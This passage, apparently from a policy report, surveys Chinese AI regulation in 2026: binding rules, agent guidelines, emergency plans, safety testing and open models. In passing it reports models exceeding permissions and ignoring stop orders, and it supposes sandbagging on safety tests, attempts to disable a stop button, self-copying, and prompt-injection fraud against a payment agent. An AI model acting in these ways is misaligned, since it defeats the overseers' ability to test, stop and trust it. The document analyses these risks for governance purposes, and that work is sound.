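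If a software firm sells the same agent to 100,000 companies, the grade should rise to "major", although the agent itself has not changed. One flaw could let criminals rob all of the companies in a single night, and suppliers across the country would go unpaid.

Intelligence is the hardest factor to judge. A more capable agent is less likely to fall for the fraudster's invoice but more likely to find a way around its payment limit. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and two careful assessors could easily give this agent different grades. TC260 began work on a formal grading standard ten days after releasing version 2.0, which should make grades more consistent.

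The industry guide also has five levels, L1 to L5, but they measure how strong an agent's protection is. L3 is for autonomous assistants that can withstand fairly serious attacks, and a cautious company would probably want at least L3 for its accounts. Xinhua's website reports that the guide requires human review of every movement of funds in financial services. The reason for that rule also applies to a trading company's payments, even though a trading company isn't a financial service.

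#### Who approves the payments

The May guidelines would leave the final decision to the user, so the agent should prepare payments and an employee should approve them. This works well for ten payments a day. At 300 a day, the employee will soon approve them all without looking and will no longer control them in practice.

It would be better to let the agent pay small bills to known suppliers and require a person to telephone the supplier whenever bank details change. That would stop the fraudster even if the hidden text fooled the agent. The company also has to plan for retiring the agent, because a forgotten login can still be used to move money. TC260 published a separate guideline on 1 July that covers agents from assessment to decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

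Version 2.0 also warns of a secondary risk, that relying on AI could weaken people's own abilities. Wen Ping later raised a similar concern in *Qiushi*. After a few years, the employee who approves the payments would still have the final say but might no longer know when to refuse.

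## Whether Chinese law binds AI developers

Chinese law imposes duties on companies that offer AI to the Chinese public. It requires much less of a company that is still developing a model or only uses it internally, however powerful the model is. Such a company may most need TC260's advice on stop buttons and circuit breakers, but it can ignore that advice without penalty.

### The Interim Measures, step by step

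The Interim Measures of 2023 are still the main binding rule for generative AI, and whether they apply depends on who can use the service. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China" (translated by the law firm Han Kun, 2023). Foreign companies must comply too. In July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple, Samsung and five Chinese brands had completed the required filing for AI that runs on their phones, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

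The same article contains the exemption that matters most for advanced AI. The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun read this as exempting both research and internal use. A company could therefore train the most capable model in the world and use it internally without being covered by the Measures.

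#### Assessment and filing

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These are official phrases for products that can spread views or help people organise. They are vague, so a cautious company launching a popular chatbot will assume that they cover it.

This test reflects the drafters' concerns in 2023. A public chatbot that writes poems could easily meet it, but a model that can design a pathogen and is used only by the developer's staff does not.

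A company that offers its own model files with the CAC through the CAC's local office, while a company that builds an app on another company's filed model only registers the app with the local office. Either way, the finished product must display the model's name and number. Huawei now checks for the filing before it lets an AI app into its app store, so an unfiled product can lose its customers before any official notices it. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that older rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and cloned voices, also require filings from companies that supply the technology behind such a service.

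By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore made 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

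Companies take the duty seriously. But in September and October the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day. Although local offices share the work and many of these services are probably minor, officials are unlikely to study each model in depth.

#### Duties after launch

Providers may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms national security, or promotes terrorism, discrimination or obscenity, among other things. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as the producer of the content, so a company can't simply blame the user.

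If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. Providers must also use lawful training data, get consent for personal information, handle complaints and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. Officials who inspect a provider can ask where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

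The requirement to retrain a model is the closest the Measures come to a duty to align it, because the company has to change how the model behaves. However, the duty applies only after the model produces illegal content. A model that deliberately does badly on a safety test hasn't produced illegal content, and no clause in the Measures covers this behavior.

The penalties have a similar limit. Regulators can suspend a service when the provider refuses to correct it, and Article 20 lets them act against foreign services that break the rules. Suspension is a powerful threat to a company with millions of users, but it cannot be used against a laboratory that offers no public service.

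### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

Under Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the state should promote new AI technology but also tighten ethical oversight, guard against risks and supervise security. Legal 500 notes that the article contains no detailed compliance obligations, so it is hard to see how a developer could break it. It may still matter later, because the CAC can now base new duties on a law that deals with AI risk.

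Lawmakers gave the article little emphasis. Zhao Leji, who chairs the NPC Standing Committee, told the full congress in his *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026) that the revision strengthened legal accountability in cybersecurity and the protection of data and personal information, but he didn't mention AI in that passage.

The ethics review rules, in force on a trial basis since March 2026, require more of developers. Most AI projects need approval from an ethics committee that the organisation sets up itself. According to the Legal 500 guide, outside experts may also have to review three kinds of high-risk work: AI that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. The guide lists "loss of human control over safety-critical applications" among the concerns behind these rules.

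This is the rule most likely to apply to a model before anyone outside the company uses it. Its weakness is the internal committee, whose members would sometimes have to tell their own employer to stop a project it had spent heavily on.

### AI companions

Chinese regulators can write specific rules once they have settled on a harm, as they did for human-like AI companions. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

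A provider must make clear that the companion is a machine. It may not design the product to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or get them addicted, and it may not exploit a person's age or illness to talk them into unwise spending or giving away property. Minors and old people get extra protection. According to Merits & Tree, a provider also can't reduce its liability by citing the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

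That last principle would be useful well beyond AI companions. If a company's agent breaks into a bank's computers, the company will want to argue that nobody told the agent to do it. But these rules cover only services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction, so they don't apply to coding agents.

The companion rules protect a kind of human control, since they limit how far a machine can manipulate its user. They are also enforceable, which makes them a more serious commitment than most of what officials have said about loss of control.

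### Many documents on agents, few duties

The share of Chinese businesses using AI agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to survey data in Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026). Officials have written a good deal about agents in response, but little of it is legally binding yet.

The main domestic text is the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents, which three departments issued in 2026. The Opinions list 19 typical uses of agents. They are most likely the May guidelines under which developers should be able to interrupt an agent and should leave the final decision to its user. In Chinese government usage, "opinions" are policy documents that guide officials and warn companies but carry no penalties.

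They are also partly a plan to spread agents. Xinhua lists them among the reasons agents are growing so fast, and describes loss of control over agents' behaviour as one of the risks holding back their large-scale use. This is a fair commercial point, but it treats safety as something customers need before they will buy, and customers may not notice the rarer and more serious dangers.

#### The CAC's international initiative

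On 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's keynote, the CAC proposed an initiative, *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), on how AI agents in different countries should recognise and work with one another. Its ten appeals are mostly about common standards, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries. They use the verbs "call on", "encourage", "support" and "welcome", and do not bind any country or company.

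The sixth appeal calls for a safety framework that covers an agent's whole life, for responsible release, and for attention to what agents mean for cybersecurity. It also calls for agents never to cross the "safety bottom line" or the "red line" of human dignity, but the initiative does not define either line.

The first appeal is in some tension with the official position. The CAC wants groups of agents to develop from "controllable interaction" (可控交互) towards "autonomous coordination" (自主协同). Engineers would probably read this as an efficiency goal, since agents that wait for a person at every step are slow. But agents that coordinate among themselves are harder to supervise. The initiative also does not include Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control, although he spoke at the same conference that day.

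#### The Ethics-Safety Guidelines

Human control is central to the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, which TC260 published in May 2026. The guidelines state that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans" and ask developers to build in human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages. They say people should keep the ability to judge, supervise, intervene and correct, so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. They also advise users to use AI in moderation and not to let it replace real relationships.

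Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation. Their involvement is a good sign, because it means some developers of leading Chinese models have endorsed the principle. But the text is a self-described "principle-based and reference technical document", so a company that ignores it commits no offence. It also concerns applications, so a laboratory that is still training a general model could reasonably say that most of the advice does not apply to it.

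#### Standards and phones

In mid-2026, regulators published China's first national standards on how AI agents connect. The standards give each agent an identity code and credentials so that people can trace what it did, which would help investigators after an accident. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) gives their number as GB/Z 185. The prefix GB/Z marks a guidance document, which is even weaker than a recommended standard. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reported that in November twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pact on agents at a conference in Wuzhen.

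Phones may become the exception. An existing State Council regulation requires manufacturers to get a network access licence before selling a phone in China. In November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology moved to tighten this system for devices that contain agents, according to China.com.cn's *工和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compared the change to making preinstalled agents carry a licence to work. If the ministry makes an agent's safety a condition of the phone's licence, a manufacturer whose agent fails will be unable to sell the phone, a stronger sanction than any in the Opinions.

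### What regulators have punished

A Chinese regulator first publicized penalties under the Interim Measures in June 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025). The CAC's Shanghai office had ordered generative AI services offline for skipping the security assessment or lacking safeguards. Three companies put theirs back online without approval, and officials summoned them, ordered them to correct the violations and opened formal investigations.

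Most of the harms were to individuals. One website had cloned a user's voice without consent. Other services let people generate fake images of public figures, instructions for exposing someone's private details, and pornographic or violent pictures.

Enforcement expanded greatly in April 2026, when the CAC began a national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. The campaign targeted models without filings, weak content filters, unlabeled AI-made content, and "data poisoning", which means planting material in training data to corrupt a model. By early July regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, over 6 million pieces of content, some 26,000 accounts and nine open-source datasets, according to the CAC figures in Merits & Tree's bulletin. In Beijing, they acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps, as Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026)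 reported in October.

The 14,000 products, which include websites and individual agents, are more than six times the number of services and apps that companies had filed or registered by October, so many of them had probably never been filed or registered. The rules therefore bind large companies with a reputation to protect much more firmly than the thousands of small companies that copy the large ones.

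In the campaign's second phase, the CAC planned to focus on false information, vulgar and violent content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online trolls. In its summary of the first phase, the CAC came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers when it cited the Chinese company MiniMax as an example of good conduct for blocking people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

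Chinese courts have dealt with a similar range of harms. Legal 500 describes lawsuits over copyright, the use of people's names and faces in AI companions, cloned voices and made-up answers. In the case about made-up answers, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product. This generally helps AI companies, because the claimant has to show that the provider was at fault.

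None of these cases concerned a model that deceived its testers, resisted shutdown or helped somebody build a weapon. Regulators might still act against the developer of such a model, but with no such case to go on, nobody outside the government knows which rule they would use.

### The long wait for an AI law

Under a 2017 government plan, China was to have a first framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law among the bills to prepare for the NPC Standing Committee. In its 2025 plan, the State Council dropped the draft and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI".

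Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in Legal Daily that the AI law's absence from the yearly plan did not make it less important or urgent. She pointed out that other laws, including the Stamp Tax Law, had disappeared from the yearly plans and still passed, and that officials wanted to coordinate an AI law with narrower ones. She may well be right about the procedure, but a general promise to legislate is easier to postpone than a named bill that some department has been assigned to write.

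The wording became stronger again on 11 May 2026, when the preface to the State Council's new legislative plan called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan lists 14 bills to submit to the Standing Committee and another 28 to prepare, including one on cybercrime, but none on AI.

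Officials have since repeated the promise several times. The NDRC, China's planning agency, said on 31 July that it would speed up the AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, promised "foundational and comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin. He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical norms for the technology's whole life cycle. That would include training, but Wang applied the phrase to the standards and norms, which may turn out to be voluntary.

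Legal 500 found no official draft of an AI law by mid-2026. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times and meets about every two months, so even a bill that reached it early in 2027 would probably not pass before the middle of the year.

### One law or many narrow rules

Several deputies to the National People's Congress, including Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a single AI law in 2025. They argued that existing laws each regulate one element, such as data or personal information, while AI systems combine them. Cities and provinces have written their own AI regulations, but these have low legal rank and are poorly suited to a technology that crosses local borders. The deputies wanted a law that bans some uses, strictly controls high-risk systems and leaves low-risk ones largely alone, much as the European Union's AI Act does.

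Zhang supports such a law for the more basic reason that, in her view, only a unified statute can settle the legal status of AI, who governs it and who pays when it causes harm. A court can't work out a complete system of liability from the rules on chatbots, AI content labels and AI companions, because each was written for a different problem.

Two groups of scholars have drafted model laws that have no legal force but go further than any current rule. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator, place special duties on developers of foundation models (the large general models on which others build products) and require licences for high-risk activities. The draft from Zhang's university has stricter governance of advanced AI and fuller rules on liability.

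Zhi Zhenfeng, of the same academy, and Dai Xin of Peking University argue for narrow rules in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They say AI carries very different risks in different industries, so rules for each sector can be more precise than a general law. A tool that reads X-rays and one that recommends videos do not need the same safeguards. Courts, local governments and pilot schemes can also test what works before the national legislature writes it into a statute. Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, also favours a "tailored approach", according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

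The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Zhi and Dai also want a comprehensive law once "the necessary conditions are in place", and want to move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation. Their immediate priority is to remove legal barriers to AI development, such as unclear rules on training data. Geopolitechs expects some compromise between the current patchwork of rules and a full AI law, and considers anything like the European act unlikely.

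Narrow rules have served China quite well against deepfakes and addictive AI companions, where regulators could see the harm and write a rule for it. They are a poor fit for a model that is dangerous before it has any particular use. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a department's own rules also can't create a new licence, so the CAC could not by itself require developers to get permission before training a very powerful model. A State Council regulation could require this without a full AI law, and would probably be faster than passing one. The 2026 plan lists 24 regulations to write or revise, and none is about advanced models.

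### Which duties apply to an unreleased model?

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has trained a model that finds software flaws better than any human expert. The laboratory has not released the model, but its researchers use it to help build the next one.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What the laboratory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information | Yes | Secure its networks and handle data lawfully |
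| Ethics review measures | Probably | Take the project to its ethics committee, and perhaps to outside experts |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | Not until it offers the model to the Chinese public | Nothing yet |
| Rules on labels and companions | No | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | It addresses the state | Nothing |
| Opinions on agents, Ethics-Safety Guidelines, AI Safety Governance Framework | Only as advice | Nothing that regulators can enforce directly |

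The general laws in the first row are strict, and a serious violation can cost a company a lot of money, but they protect data and networks. The laboratory would break them if it had trained the model on stolen medical records, or if poor security let thieves into its customer database, but not merely because the model had learned to hack.

Ethics review comes closer to addressing the real danger, but the triggers for outside review fit this model badly. The model isn't meant to influence people's behaviour or public opinion, and an autonomous system needs outside review when somebody deploys it where safety is critical. The laboratory could argue that using the model as an internal research tool doesn't count as such a deployment. That argument would be weak if the model could break into a power grid, but the laboratory's own committee would be the first to consider it.

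Apart from incident reporting, none of these rules clearly requires the laboratory to tell the government before a large training run, test the model for dangerous abilities, or prove that its staff can shut the model down. Officials might learn something from the national platform where organisations register ethics reviews.

A laboratory that plans to release the model has good reason to keep records and filter its training data from the start, because the CAC will assess the service and may ask about that data. The Interim Measures therefore influence training even though they formally apply only from launch. This influence is strongest on political content, which the filing tests examine closely, and it disappears if the laboratory keeps its best model for internal use.

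The Chinese government can also put pressure on a company without a specific rule, as DiDi found when it ignored the CAC's reported request to delay its share listing. Few laboratory directors would refuse an official who asked them to stop a training run, so critics who look only at the written law will underestimate the government's control. But officials must know about a dangerous model before they can ask a laboratory to stop working on it, and laboratories have little legal duty to tell them.

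## Risk monitoring, testing before release and emergency response

The monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi asked for could help officials learn of a dangerous model in time. China has parts of all three, but it built most of them to deal with hackers, forbidden content and faulty software that people already use. It has much less in place to detect a model that has become dangerous inside a laboratory.

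| Measure | What exists | Who runs it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checks on public AI services; advice to screen what goes into and comes out of a model | The CAC and its local offices; the companies themselves | A filing or an enforcement campaign; companies should monitor all the time |
| Early warning | Public alerts about risky AI products | The national computer emergency response team; the industry ministry's vulnerability database | Officials' judgement, apparently without a fixed threshold |
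| Emergency response | The Emergency Response Law, a national plan, and TC260's guide for AI services | Central leaders for the worst emergencies, mainly local governments for the rest; companies for their own services | Serious harm, or the threat of it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Voluntary commitments and research institutes' tests | Companies and institutes | Mostly the company's own decision |

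### AI in the emergency plans

China's Emergency Response Law applies to sudden events that cause or could cause serious harm to society and need an emergency response. They may be natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies or threats to public safety such as terrorism. The law divides the government's work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. It has no separate category for AI and probably doesn't need one, because the definition depends on the harm rather than its cause. If an AI system contaminated a town's water supply, officials could treat it as an accident.

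On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee amended this law and 14 others, as Xinhua reported. The amendment is unrelated to Xi's call, less than four months earlier, for emergency response to AI risks. It changes one phrase in Article 29, so that a duty on government departments at county level and above now applies only at provincial level and above. None of the 15 amendments mentions AI. Most either reduce the number of plans that local governments must write, or update references to a new environmental code. The State Council had made similar changes to its own regulations a day earlier, to spare local officials needless paperwork.

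The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, data security and infectious diseases. They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

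The list is weak support for that inference, because it also includes data security, and most data leaks are not catastrophes. "Security" here is presumably *anquan* again, which could cover anything from a hacked chatbot to a model that escapes human control. Still, the entry gives officials a reason to prepare for AI emergencies.

Other parts of the plan may matter more in practice. The plan classes cybersecurity and data incidents as accidents, alongside fires and nuclear accidents (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). It also states that different kinds of emergency often overlap or trigger one another. This is realistic for AI, since a software failure at a power company could lead to a medical emergency within hours.

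In June 2026 the State Council issued a more detailed plan for the emergency system up to 2030, with 17 major projects. Xinhua's summary is about industrial accidents and natural disasters. It calls for more intelligent emergency management, which probably includes using AI, but does not mention accidents caused by AI.

In September 2025, TC260 issued the closest thing to an emergency manual for AI, a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. It follows the law's four phases and sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. These levels describe incidents that have already happened, unlike the Framework's five risk grades. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260 recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of what users enter into a model and what it produces. The guide covers cyberattacks that use AI, tampering with models, and hidden "backdoors" that let an attacker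 control a model later.

The guide is not binding. It is useful to a chatbot company under attack, but less useful to a laboratory whose unreleased model starts copying itself to other computers.

### The OpenClaw warnings

Early warning has had one good test, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent ran continuously, made its own decisions and could call on outside resources. Misleading instructions or bad settings could therefore lead it to take unauthorised actions.

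The national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, followed in March with a warning that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and "completely delete" emails and important production data. Regulators moved to restrict the agent at state-owned companies and government agencies. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down as soon as they saw any. Zhang and colleagues describe the episode as a limited but real case of an AI system departing from what its user intended.

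The authorities responded well to OpenClaw. Several bodies acted within weeks, without needing a new law. But OpenClaw was easy to examine because anyone could download it and look for flaws. CNCERT can't examine a model that exists only on a company's own computers unless the company allows it, and a public warning would achieve little because the public isn't using the model. The warnings about OpenClaw also came after it had become popular, which is acceptable when the danger is lost email but would be too late for an agent that could attack a power grid.

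### What companies have to report

Chinese companies must report some incidents. A chatbot provider must tell the authorities about illegal content, and general cybersecurity rules apply to an attack whether or not it involves AI. It is far from clear that a laboratory would have to report a near miss, such as a model trying and failing to disable its own stop button, if nobody was hurt, no data leaked and no user saw anything illegal. Other developers would badly want to know about such an event, much as airlines want to know about near-collisions.

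Zhang and colleagues compare China with places that have set deadlines for AI incidents in particular:

- California has required large developers since January 2026 to report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027.
- The European Union's code of practice allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they meet the EU's binding rules.

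### Who tests for dangerous abilities

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, though it was already active at the earlier Paris summit. Its leaders include three well-known scientists, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao. Soon after the association began work, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The Interim Measures predate the association and give it no role, so a company that files a chatbot with the CAC doesn't need the association's approval. Its influence seems to depend on its members' reputations and on the voluntary commitments it promotes.

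Most of the testing happens elsewhere. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for judging when a model has become too dangerous, and they published a second version a year later. The framework sets two kinds of limit. When a model nears a "yellow line", the developer should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can mean halting development or not releasing the model publicly. The first version sets these limits for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

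In biology, for example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers are supposed to check this with standard sets of questions on dangerous biological knowledge and laboratory work. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they mostly measure a model's knowledge. To find out whether a beginner could make something dangerous with the model's help, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine and textbooks.

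#### Results so far

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, published one of the few quantitative Chinese results. It evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk. One measure was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is a sensible measure because it shows how many new attackers a model might create. But the result is a year old, and models have become much better at writing software since.

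The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng works, runs a newer benchmark relevant to human control. It gives models long tasks in simulated operating systems and databases. Some models exceeded their permissions or carried on after a person told them to stop, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report does not name the models or give failure rates.

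#### Promises and publication

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A new version in July 2025 also covered the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse, and five more companies signed.

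Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies have kept these promises. Zhang and colleagues report that only three of the 13 Chinese developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed international commitments that included publishing a safety framework, but none of the three had done so by December 2025. Five of the other 17 signatories had not published one either, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies.

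Companies have a fair reason to keep some results private, since a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help the next attacker. They can still publish a summary or show the full results to a regulator.

Officials disagree a little about how well the whole system works. In the CCTV News report on version 3.0 of the Framework, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said China had built a three-layer evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei complained in the same report about gaps in regular testing, and his view fits the published evidence better.

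### A proposal to set the triggers in advance

Chinese regulators have not publicly said which test results should make a company stop work or call the government. Zhang and colleagues, researchers at Tsinghua and other Chinese, British and American universities, want them to do so. In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, they argue that China already assesses products before launch and requires incident reports, but has few ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe while developers are still building a model. By catastrophe they mean, roughly, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

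Their solution is a "frontier safety policy", in which a developer states in advance what it will do if a model has a particular dangerous ability. A company might promise, for instance, that if a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, the company will protect it against theft and delay its release until the safeguards work. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. An attraction of this approach is that people can agree on what to do if a warning sign appears without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

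For China, the researchers would use the CAC's existing filing process:

1. A company that files a public AI service would also have to submit a safety policy, with several thresholds above its current model's abilities.
2. It would have to test the model for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai laboratory's tests, and report the results.
3. If the model reached a threshold, the company would have to apply the safeguards it had promised.

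Regulators could set thresholds centrally or let companies choose their own, as California does. The researchers would also like a future AI law to include such duties. They compare the tests to the instruments that China's earthquake agency uses to detect tremors. These measures cover prevention and early warning, but an emergency would need more. For example, cloud companies could watch for a model spreading by itself and cut off its computing power.

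The proposal is practical because officials could add it to a process that companies already take seriously. But like the filing, it would miss a laboratory that kept its best model for internal use. A safety policy could also cover unreleased models, but regulators could require one only from companies that also wanted to launch something.

The tests also have to be reliable, because a model that deliberately did badly on them might appear to be below every threshold. Zhang and colleagues accept that their plan depends on good tests and on companies keeping their word. They point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and they see this as a reason to write the duties into law.

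### How 24 countries prepare for AI risks

The World Internet Conference study, published in November 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to compare governments' preparations. Zeng co-led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and a third expert. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The study excludes military AI and states that its findings do not represent the position of any person, institution or country.

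The researchers graded 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas:

- institutions;
- technical safety and evaluation;
- verification and compliance;
- monitoring and response;
- accountability;
- international cooperation.

The grades are based on public information up to 31 August 2026. A country has "relatively stable arrangements" if it gets one of the top two of five grades.

| Arrangement | Share of countries where it is relatively stable |
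|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | Around 40% |
| Red teaming and testing of whole systems | Under 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limits on what AI systems may do once deployed | About a fifth |

Governments are thus much better at watching for AI risks than at acting on them. China's arrangements seem to follow the same pattern, but the study does little to confirm this. The researchers chart each country's grades but don't total them or rank the countries, and they don't discuss China's results in the text. They find that upper-middle-income countries, a group of eight that includes China, are stronger on institutions and monitoring than on accountability and international cooperation. But the group also includes Mexico and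 Thailand, whose AI industries are far smaller than China's, so its average is weak evidence about China.

The grades can also understate how prepared a country is. The researchers counted only rules that mention AI, so a country with strict rules on reporting cyber incidents could still do badly on incident reporting. They recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which penalises governments that prepare in secret.

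The researchers write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it could control superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance in most important areas. They say work that might lead to it should proceed "cautiously until adequate safety and controllability have been established". This goes further than anything Xi has said in public, but it is less surprising from Zeng, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

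### An AI agent causes a blackout

Suppose a state-owned power company in an inland province uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance and allows it to take power lines out of service. A manager tells it to clear the backlog by the end of the month. One night the agent takes eleven lines out at once, and 400,000 homes and two hospitals lose power.

| Stage | Who or what covers it | Where the AI rules name nobody, or leave a gap |
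|---|---|---|
| Before use | Ethics review, perhaps with outside experts, because the agent is highly autonomous and safety is critical | The Interim Measures don't apply to internal use, so the CAC need not assess the agent |
| Detection | The company's control room | No AI body has the clear job of finding out whether the agent, a hacker or a faulty switch was to blame |
| Stopping the agent | The company's staff; official guidelines ask developers to make agents interruptible | The guidelines are only advice |
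| Reporting | General rules on electricity and cybersecurity | No clear duty to report that an AI agent was the cause, or to tell its developer |
| Warning other users | CNCERT and the industry ministry's database | No fixed trigger for a warning |
| Emergency response | Local government, or central leaders if the harm is grave enough | No AI specialist with a clear place in the chain of command |
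| Review | TC260's guide asks providers of AI services to review their own response | No independent investigator of AI accidents |

China would probably handle the blackout itself well. Officials have long experience with power failures, and hospitals can run on generators even if no one knows what went wrong. Electricity industry rules may also fill some of the gaps in the last column.

Finding the cause would be harder because, in the control room, an agent taking lines out of service looks much like a hacker using the agent's stolen login. CNCERT's experts would know how to look for a hacker, but to rule out the agent, someone would have to go through its records and work out why it chose those eleven lines, probably with the developer's help. If the engineers wrongly blamed a hacker, they might change the passwords and restore the agent's access, which could lead to a second blackout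 the next night.

The delay would matter even more if other companies used the same agent. Regulators could tell state-owned companies to switch it off, as they restricted OpenClaw, and the state owns most of China's grid. But regulators would first have to learn that the agent caused the accident. The people who knew this would work for the company and the developer, and both would have a reason not to report it, because the accident would embarrass the company and could hurt the developer's sales.

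## Whether open models can be kept under control

Once a developer posts a model's trained parameters, or weights, nobody can recall them. Chinese regulators could tell state-owned power companies to switch off a faulty agent, but they can't do the same for an open-weight model that people worldwide have downloaded. Such models also suit poorer countries because no foreign company or government can take them away. Open models therefore make it hard for China to keep its promises of both human control and access for everyone.

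### Why officials favour release

In his July keynote, Xi asked countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", mainly as a way to drive growth. Releasing models openly also helps poorer users. For example, a university in Nairobi could download a Chinese model, train it further on Swahili and run it on its own computers without paying the developer.

There is also a safety argument for open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made it to the UN Security Council in September. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems, his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

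The story supports both sides. People who defend a network have to study attack code, and a model can't easily tell them from criminals. A model that helped Hugging Face would probably also help an attacker who asked the same questions.

TC260 also criticizes closed models in version 3.0 of its Framework, writing that their makers alone design the safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit those rules, and users can't adjust them.

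### What the Framework says about open models

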